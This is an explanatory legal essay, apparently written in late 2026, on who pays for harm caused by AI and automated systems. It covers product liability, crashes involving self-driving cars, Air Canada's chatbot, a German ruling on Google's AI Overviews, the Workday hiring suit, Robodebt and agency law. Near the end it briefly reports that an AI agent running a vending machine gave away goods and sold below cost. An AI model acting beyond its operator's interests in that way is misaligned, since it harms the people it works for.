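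Each member state must write the directive into its own law, and many are late. About two months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and the German article *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* confirms that it applies from 9 December. Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant usually cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for losses the delay caused.

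### One claim, step by step

If a manufacturer supplied an infusion pump in March 2027, in a country that has adopted the new rules, those rules apply. An identical pump supplied in November 2026 falls under the 1985 law, unless a later update changed it so much that it counts as a new product.

The patient begins by asking the court for evidence under Article 9. She needs enough facts to make her claim plausible, and she can point out that the pump gave her 12 mg of morphine in two hours, when the hospital's guidelines suggest about 1 mg an hour for someone like her. She does not have to explain how the software went wrong. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the pump's logs, test results, the software's version history and reports of similar accidents.

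The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who reads them. The judge can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than as raw data. But Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant holds. If the hospital has the only record of what the nurse typed, the patient depends on national rules to get it.

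Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the patient, but lets her rely on several presumptions. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the logs, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Delivering a day's supply in ten minutes would be an obvious malfunction, but a rate of 6 mg an hour may not be, since some patients need that much.

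Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything. The nurse entered the correct weight, but the two sides' experts disagree about whether the model responded properly to the patient's breathing. The court must presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult for the claimant, for example because the technology is complex, and she shows that a defect is likely. She might show this by pointing to four other overdoses that followed the same software update. The Directive does not require her to explain which features of the AI system make proof so difficult.

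How much this presumption helps a claimant depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, which takes much more than a 51% probability, so claimants there benefit substantially from having to show only that a defect is likely. In Ireland, claimants already win if their account is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little. National versions of the rule also differ, although the Directive is supposed to make them uniform. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so claimants there would need to show less difficulty.

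Once the court accepts that the pump was defective, it presumes causation if the injury is typical of that defect. Too much morphine typically stops people breathing, so the patient benefits from this presumption. If she had suffered a heart attack two days later instead, she would have to prove that the defect caused it, or show that this was likely but excessively difficult to prove.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Its best evidence might be a log showing that the nurse had entered the wrong concentration of morphine. The claim could still succeed, because such mistakes are foreseeable and a pump that accepts a sixfold overdose without a warning may be defective for that reason. If the pump is defective, the nurse's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient under Article 13. The manufacturer can only try to recover part of the money from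 the hospital under national law. The patient's own fault, however, could reduce her compensation.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden of proof. They do lighten it for a patient who can point to four similar accidents after the same update. A patient who can show only that she had a bad reaction while attached to a pump would probably still lose. Cases between these two will depend largely on how courts interpret "plausible" and "likely", which the Directive does not define.

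### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. An alert driver could have stopped in about half that distance. The system then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away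 from a crossing. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response by another second, because Uber had programmed it to do so to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers ineffectively and doing too little to keep them alert. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It recorded its drivers on camera but seldom checked the footage.

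Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed amount. In March 2019 the prosecutor who reviewed the case announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but gave little explanation. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

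Uber therefore paid, while only Vasquez faced punishment. She failed at her one task, but she had no part in the decisions about the software, the disabled brakes or the size of the crew. Because Uber settled, no civil court decided its share of the fault.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and a company after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit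 a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

Much of the evidence was against McGee. He told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also agreed that watching the road was his job even with Autopilot on. One of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have crashed even without Autopilot.

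But the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and it did not sound an alarm or brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on this unlit two-lane road. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which cut off Autopilot after repeated warnings about inattention. He often got round them by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

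The jury had to decide whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had previously defended such cases by blaming the driver. This had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and was on the plaintiff's side of the case. In this case, Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not bought the car or read its warnings.

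In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks this down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. If the first two amounts, $42.6 million in total, are Tesla's 33% share of the compensation, the jury must have valued the whole loss at about $129 million. Florida law generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla does not owe the other $86 million or so. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog.

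Under European law, if a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation, however careless McGee had been, and would then have to recover what it could from him. Few drivers have $86 million, so the manufacturer would bear a shortfall that Florida's rule leaves to the victims. But the Directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less for pain and suffering, so Tesla's total bill would almost certainly have been smaller.

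Tesla (2025) asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that the jury should not have heard statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. It also argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against it, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports.

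Tesla's appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported the company's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. The plaintiffs argue that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal judges could still reduce the damages or overturn the verdict. Even if they uphold it, a jury's findings do not bind later courts.

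The case also shows how much a claimant can depend on the manufacturer's records. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but that an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered them from a chip in the car. Tesla argued in its challenge to the verdict that the judge should not have admitted evidence about the data. Under Article 10 of the European Directive, courts presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose relevant data it has.

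### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes some of these decisions away from juries by settling in advance who is responsible for the driving. Before a car can legally drive itself in Great Britain, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must accept responsibility for how it drives. This company will often be the manufacturer or the software developer.

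The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, prosecutors cannot charge her with offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or careless driving. She must still be fit to drive, meet other duties such as having insurance, and take over if the car signals her to with enough notice. If the car drives badly, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information.

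Injured people claim under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The victim must still show that the car caused the accident, but she avoids most of the argument about evidence that the infusion pump patient faces. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

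The 2024 Act's protection for users would not have helped either Vasquez or McGee. It applies only when nobody needs to monitor the road in order to intervene immediately, and both were supposed to be monitoring it. McGee's case might still have gone differently because the Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. Before he bought his car, Tesla had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although there is no evidence that he saw it.

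Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into operation in the second half of 2027. For other automated products, the UK still relies on a 1987 law based on the EU's old rules. The Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that this law should cover software and AI, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), but the proposal is only a consultation.

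### A careful human or a comparable machine?

All these laws need a standard for deciding whether a machine performed badly enough for someone to be liable. Courts could ask what a careful person, or another machine of the same kind, would have done in its place.

The Automated Vehicles Act uses the human standard: the government's safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. The American writers William Widen and Philip Koopman have similarly proposed that courts hold a "computer driver" to the duty of care that a human driver owes, and make the manufacturer responsible for its failures. Judges and juries understand this standard, and victims do not lose protection when software replaces a driver. It also works well for mistakes that no attentive person would make, such as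 detecting Herzberg from 110 metres away but forgetting where she had been each time she was reclassified.

The standard of a careful human driver is too lenient for a machine that has better senses than people. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses an unlit road in front of a car doing 45 mph. A careful driver sees her at 40 metres, takes a second and a half to react, brakes hard and hits her at about 37 mph. A car with laser sensors can detect her at 100 metres and stop within about 40. But a software fault delays detection until she is 25 metres away, and the car hits her at about 31 mph. Because it hits her at a lower speed than the careful driver would, it meets the human standard, even though the same car without the fault would have stopped before reaching her.

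A court would catch this fault if it compared the car with similar machines, but it would have to decide which ones count as similar. If it always chose the safest machine on the market, every other manufacturer would be liable for accidents that only that machine would have avoided. The Directive partly prevents this by providing that a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. A court can still consider the better product along with other evidence, such as how little it would have cost the manufacturer to add the same feature.

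The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argued in 2018 that if machines become safer than people but their makers face stricter liability, the law will discourage a change that would save lives. He proposed judging such machines by the ordinary negligence standard, and eventually judging people against what a reasonable computer would do.

Whether stricter liability has this effect depends on how much safer the machines are. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year and have to pay for 60 of those injuries, because a careful driver could not have avoided the other 40. If self-driving cars injured 20 people instead, and the companies responsible had to pay for every injury, they would pay for a third as many as the drivers do. If the cars injured 70, the companies would pay for more injuries than the drivers do, even though the cars were safer. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury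 crashes is close to the first case, so Abbott's argument is weak for a system that performs that well. It is stronger for a new system that is only slightly safer than human drivers.

Courts can combine two standards, treating a careful person's performance as the minimum and also asking whether the manufacturer left out a safety measure that was already available and affordable. Uber's car would have failed both. In simulations that Volvo ran for the federal investigators, the emergency braking that Uber had switched off avoided the collision in 17 of 20 scenarios and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

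The comparison was unusually easy in that case because the better system was already in the car. A claimant who wants to compare one company's driving software with a competitor's needs data from both, but Article 9 of the Directive gives her access only to the defendant's.

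## Who pays when an automated decision costs someone money, care or work?

Suppose a lender's model wrongly treats a baker's seasonal income as a sign of financial trouble and rejects her application for a £30,000 loan for a new oven. She borrows the money elsewhere, pays £1,800 a year more in interest, and loses a catering contract worth £8,000 while she waits. Her loss is purely economic, so the European directive would not help her, and nor would negligence law in most common-law courts. She also has no contract with the lender to sue under. Data protection or credit reporting law might help if the lender held false information about her, but its figures are correct and only the prediction was poor.

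The same gap affects people who choose to use AI systems. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The directive would not make the agent's developer bear those losses.

People who lose money, care or work because of an automated decision therefore need another legal route. The routes available to them depend mainly on who made the decision and whether anyone relied on a false statement.

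### A chatbot's false promise

Negligence law makes an exception, called negligent misrepresentation, for people who lose money by relying on careless information or advice. This was the basis of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

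Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that relying on the answer was reasonable and caused a loss. Most claims for pure economic loss fail because the claimant can't establish a duty of care, but this was easy for Moffatt as a customer of the airline.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. Air Canada also said that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal replied that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Finally,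 the airline claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never produced them.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what it said Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The two ticket prices listed in the decision add up to C$10 more than the fare total the tribunal used, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.

Courts do not have to follow this decision. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* notes that it hears only claims of up to C$5,000. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that could prove careful testing might persuade a judge that an occasional false answer was not negligent. A company that submitted its contract terms might also do better, although Barnes Law's *AI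 Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) notes that English statutes restrict clauses that limit liability and that a very general exclusion may give little protection.

Moffatt's claim was unusually easy to prove. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, the airline's page contradicted it, and an employee had admitted by email that the words were misleading. Nobody had to explain how the software produced the answer. The baker has no such evidence, because the lender truthfully told her that it had refused the loan. Only the lender relied on the faulty prediction, and negligent misrepresentation mainly protects the person who receives wrong information, not the person it is about.

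### A false statement to other people

Defamation and similar laws protect people and companies against false statements made about them to others. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich applied German law of this kind to AI in LG München I (2026). The case concerned the reputation of two publishing companies, so it is only an analogy for decisions about loans, benefits or jobs.

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary that its AI writes from search results, claimed that the business lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changed its name. The software had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. Their lawyers complained on 2 February, first by email and then through Google's online form. Eight days later Google still showed a similar summary, and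 on 24 February it asked the lawyers for more information.

Google argued that the links in the summary showed readers that it was based on other people's websites, and that Google was not adopting the claims as its own. The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure, and because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. Google took a similar position after the ruling, telling The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

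Google also argued that readers can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court held that a reader's ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it. The summary could be understood without the links and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the case is unusual for its theory of liability. German courts had generally required a search engine to act against other people's content only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead treated the summary as Google's own statement. They reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because they could not sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made.

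The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but did not award damages. German courts can order someone to stop without finding fault, but they generally require fault to award compensation. Google said in June that it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

A fraud-detection company that wrongly tells a bank that a customer works with a known swindler is in a similar position to Google. It could hardly defend itself by saying the bank might have checked. But most automated assessments are less definite. If a model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default and she later repays, that does not prove the figure was false.

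In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier discusses both rulings and argues that companies should be liable for their AI as they would be for an employee doing the same work. Otherwise, they could escape liability for mistakes by replacing writers or advisers with software. This argument is strong when employees' mistakes already create liability. It does not help the baker, because the lender would not have owed her compensation for a human loan officer's mistake about her income either.

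### Job applicants and Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the American company Workday. He received only rejections, often within minutes, as Chang (2026) describes in *Algorithm as Agent*. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

His case, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on disparate impact, the American term for discrimination through a neutral-looking rule. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the claimants are trying to show statistically significant differences in outcomes between groups. Mobley's own rejections cannot show this. An applicant with a 2% chance of getting each of 100 jobs would be rejected for all of them about 13% of the time, even if every decision was fair. He needs results from many applicants to many employers, and Workday is the company those applications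 have in common.

Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that Workday became employers' agent when they delegated part of their hiring to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this argument to proceed, though she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She reasoned that, on his account, the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". Unlike vicarious liability, Mobley's theory makes the agent itself liable.

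This theory is weakest on control. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer cannot see how Workday's model ranks people. Leaving more to the software makes it easier to show that the employer delegated the decision, but harder to show that it controlled the result. Chang answers that the employer can still override a result, switch a feature off, audit the output or end the contract, and that agency law requires only the right to control, not its use. But the customers of almost any software company can cancel their contracts, so Chang also has to distinguish Workday from a company that merely stores applications. Chang does this by looking at how much weight the software's score carries in the decision, which may vary from one employer to the next.

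Changes in federal policy have not ended the case. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In April the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. Chang points out that neither step changed the wording of the statutes, and applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

Judge Lin preliminarily approved a collective claim for age discrimination in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software treats things such as employment gaps as signs of disability, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. She has also ruled that the federal age law protects job applicants against disparate impact, and in July she refused to let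 Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday argues that two federal appeals courts have taken the opposite view, HR Dive reports, so the age claim could still fail.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In September 2026 the claimants asked to represent groups that could include millions of applicants. They say that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that design discriminates. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

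Workday says each employer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that there is no evidence that the disputed features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of these features and from nearly 500 that had not. This last argument is weak because both kinds of employer can reject applicants even if one kind rejects older people much more often.

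If Lin breaks up the group, Workday wants the members' claims dismissed, with each member still free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few are likely to sue, because the statistical evidence would cost far more than most of them could recover.

Even as a group, the claimants have had trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Workday had told the public about its testing, but that the judge did not think these statements removed the protection. Workday can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results from people who allege bias.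 The judge also held that Workday did not control its customers' data on applicants, although some of those customers had told the claimants to get it from Workday. Workday says the data the claimants did obtain contain no ages.

Experts told CNA that few rejected applicants have sued over employers' use of AI, partly because applicants do not know when an employer uses it. An employer can also defeat a discrimination claim before any court has decided whether it used AI, as shown by two recent decisions discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026).

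A successful claim would still leave some losses uncompensated. For disparate impact by race, sex or disability, the main federal statutes allow lost pay and orders to change the practice, but not damages for distress. Lost pay is also hard to divide. If a tool unfairly screened 500 people out of one job that paid $50,000 a year, only one could have been hired. If a court divided the lost pay equally, each person would get $100 for each year.

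### When the state makes the mistake

A government can take money from people without suing them first, by cutting their benefits or keeping their tax refunds. Some of the largest documented failures of automated decision-making happened this way in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands. The systems mostly applied simple rules that officials had chosen. Only the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases, and it used that model to select files for inspection.

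Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax office records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply proof such as old payslips, the system divided the annual income equally across the year's 26 fortnights. It then demanded repayment of any benefits above what someone with that average income was entitled to.

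A example with simplified benefit rules shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She earns nothing while claiming and correctly receives 13 × A$550 = A$7,150. The system divides her A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. That income would entitle her to 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100 a fortnight, or A$1,300 in all, so the system bills her for the other A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary.

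When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its *Report* (2023) that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that income averaging had no proper legal basis. From March 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside several of these debts as unlawful. The department did not appeal against his decisions, which were unpublished, and kept sending the same demands to other people. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato.

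Taxpayers paid for the correction. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million more under the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the claimants alleged, based on evidence from the royal commission, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those still employed faced penalties such as reprimands and fines, but the inquiry could not penalise those who had left.

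Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013 to find fraudulent claims. MiDAS looked for differences between what workers and employers had reported, and it could spread a worker's pay over weeks when she had not worked, much as Robodebt did. It then sent her a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account she had stopped using, and could record fraud if she did not reply. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so a false finding over $2,000 could produce a bill for $10,000 plus interest. The agency could take this from her wages and tax refunds.

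The state later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015 and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by MiDAS alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Human involvement may have reduced errors, though staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, too many errors remained for it to be an effective check.

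Michigan ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, finished its review in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. It also replaced the agency's director. People who had suffered further harm, such as bankruptcy, waited longer for compensation. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after the system began.

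The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and required them to pay part of the cost themselves. If a family could prove it had paid only €1,300 of a required €1,500, the authority could demand the whole year's allowance back, perhaps €15,000. It also labelled many parents as fraudsters on thin evidence and refused them ordinary repayment plans. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which applications officials would examine, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials made the decisions, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

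A parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The compensation scheme covers cases from as early as 2005, so some families waited 15 years. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the total cost will run to billions of euros. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation.

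These cases are better evidence of what institutions do with a faulty system than of how accurately modern AI decides. Robodebt's fault was simple enough for anyone to find with a calculator and a few payslips. All three agencies treated a suspicion as a fact unless the affected person could disprove it, and the agencies in Australia and Michigan had automated away much of the checking with employers. Robodebt also shows that a successful appeal may correct one person's debt but leave the rule in place for everybody else. A learning model could make errors harder to challenge, because the shop worker could disprove her average income with payslips but would have no obvious way to disprove a risk score.

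### What each claimant has to know and prove

Unlike the baker, people whose money the state has taken unlawfully can claim it back without proving carelessness. They can rely on the law of restitution, which requires someone to return money he had no right to take. The judge who approved the 2021 Robodebt settlement considered the restitution claim strong but the negligence claim much less certain, because it was unclear whether the government owed benefit recipients a duty of care. The settlement money therefore went to people in proportion to how much the government had taken from them and how long it had kept it, not to how much distress they had suffered.

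The routes differ in how much a claimant has to find out before she can start:

| Route | What she must know | What she must prove | What she usually cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | What the other party promised | That it broke the promise and caused her loss | Losses that the terms validly exclude or cap |
| Negligent misrepresentation | That the information she received was false | A duty of care, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss | Losses from a false assessment that only someone else relied on |
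| Discrimination | That a system screened her, and how it treated other groups | That it put a protected group at a disadvantage; the defendant may then try to justify it | Losses from errors that affect all groups alike |
| Restitution from the state | How the state calculated her debt | That it took her money without a legal basis | Distress, lost work and other consequences |

A patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment can start by comparing the refusal with her policy. A job applicant like Mobley must first learn that an employer used the software, then obtain records about thousands of other applicants from companies that do not want to release them.

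Whether people can recover a loss depends on its size as much as on the evidence. If a faulty system costs 10,000 people £300 each, they lose £3 million in total, but none of them will spend £2,000 on a lawyer to recover £300. A small-claims tribunal helps only if the case is simple, as Moffatt's was. A group claim spreads the cost of experts over everyone affected, which is why Workday's attempt to break up the group matters so much to both sides.

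The baker would still have no claim if all 10,000 people joined her. If the lender's model had rejected disproportionately many women or ethnic minority applicants, she might have been able to use discrimination law. But the model makes errors about seasonal businesses of every kind, and their owners are not a protected group. She loses the £8,000 contract and pays the extra interest, while the lender loses only the profit it would have made on her loan.

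## Who answers when an AI agent exceeds its instructions?

The baker lost money because of a lender's decision about her. People who choose to use an AI agent can also lose money if it does something they never asked for. Human agents sometimes do this too, and courts have long had rules for it.

### When a human agent goes too far

Suppose a café owner sends an employee to buy a second-hand coffee machine and tells him to spend no more than $2,000, but the employee agrees to pay a dealer $5,000. He has no actual authority to do this, because actual authority covers only what the owner told him he could do and what he could reasonably infer from it.

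The owner may have to pay anyway. If she has often sent the employee to this dealer and paid similar bills without complaint, the dealer can reasonably believe the employee is allowed to spend that much. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it depends on what the owner led the dealer to believe, not on what the employee claimed. She can also ratify the purchase, which means accepting it afterwards when she knows the important facts.

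If an employee disobeys the owner's instructions when buying something for her business, whoever loses money can sue him. If the owner has to pay $5,000 for a machine worth $3,500, she can sue him for the $1,500 difference. If she doesn't have to pay, the dealer can sue him, because the law treats anyone who claims to act for somebody else as promising that he has the authority. The employee may be unable to pay, but the risk of a lawsuit or dismissal gives him a reason to follow instructions.

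Software has no money and no legal duties, so neither the user nor a third party can recover a loss from it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrument of the person who uses it. The loss therefore stays with the user or the third party, unless one of them has a claim against the developer.

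It is also harder to work out what a user has authorised. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, points out in Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news article, that consumers approve goals rather than every click. A user who asks an agent to cut her household bills may or may not want it to cancel her home insurance. A sensible employee would ask her, and an agent can too, but people who receive many such requests tend to stop reading them.

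### Contracts made by software

American law has long accepted that programs can make binding contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because software helped make it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

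Neither statute explains in detail when an AI agent's action is attributable to its user. The official comments on the uniform act describe a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left courts to adapt the rules to them.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. A shop that put such an agent in charge of its prices would probably have to honour most of the cheap sales, because it had presented the agent to customers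 as able to set prices. It would have a better chance of cancelling a sale if the buyer knew the price was a mistake.

When software makes a deal, courts have to decide whose knowledge matters. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known, and found that he had not known the other side would trade by mistake. This test is less useful for an agent based on a language model, because no programmer chooses the prices it will accept.

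The uniform act lets a person cancel some mistaken transactions. If she orders 100 chairs instead of 10, and the seller's program gives her no chance to correct the number, she can cancel the order if she acts promptly. But the rule covers only errors that she makes herself, so it doesn't help her if her own agent orders the 100 chairs.

### California's ban on one defence

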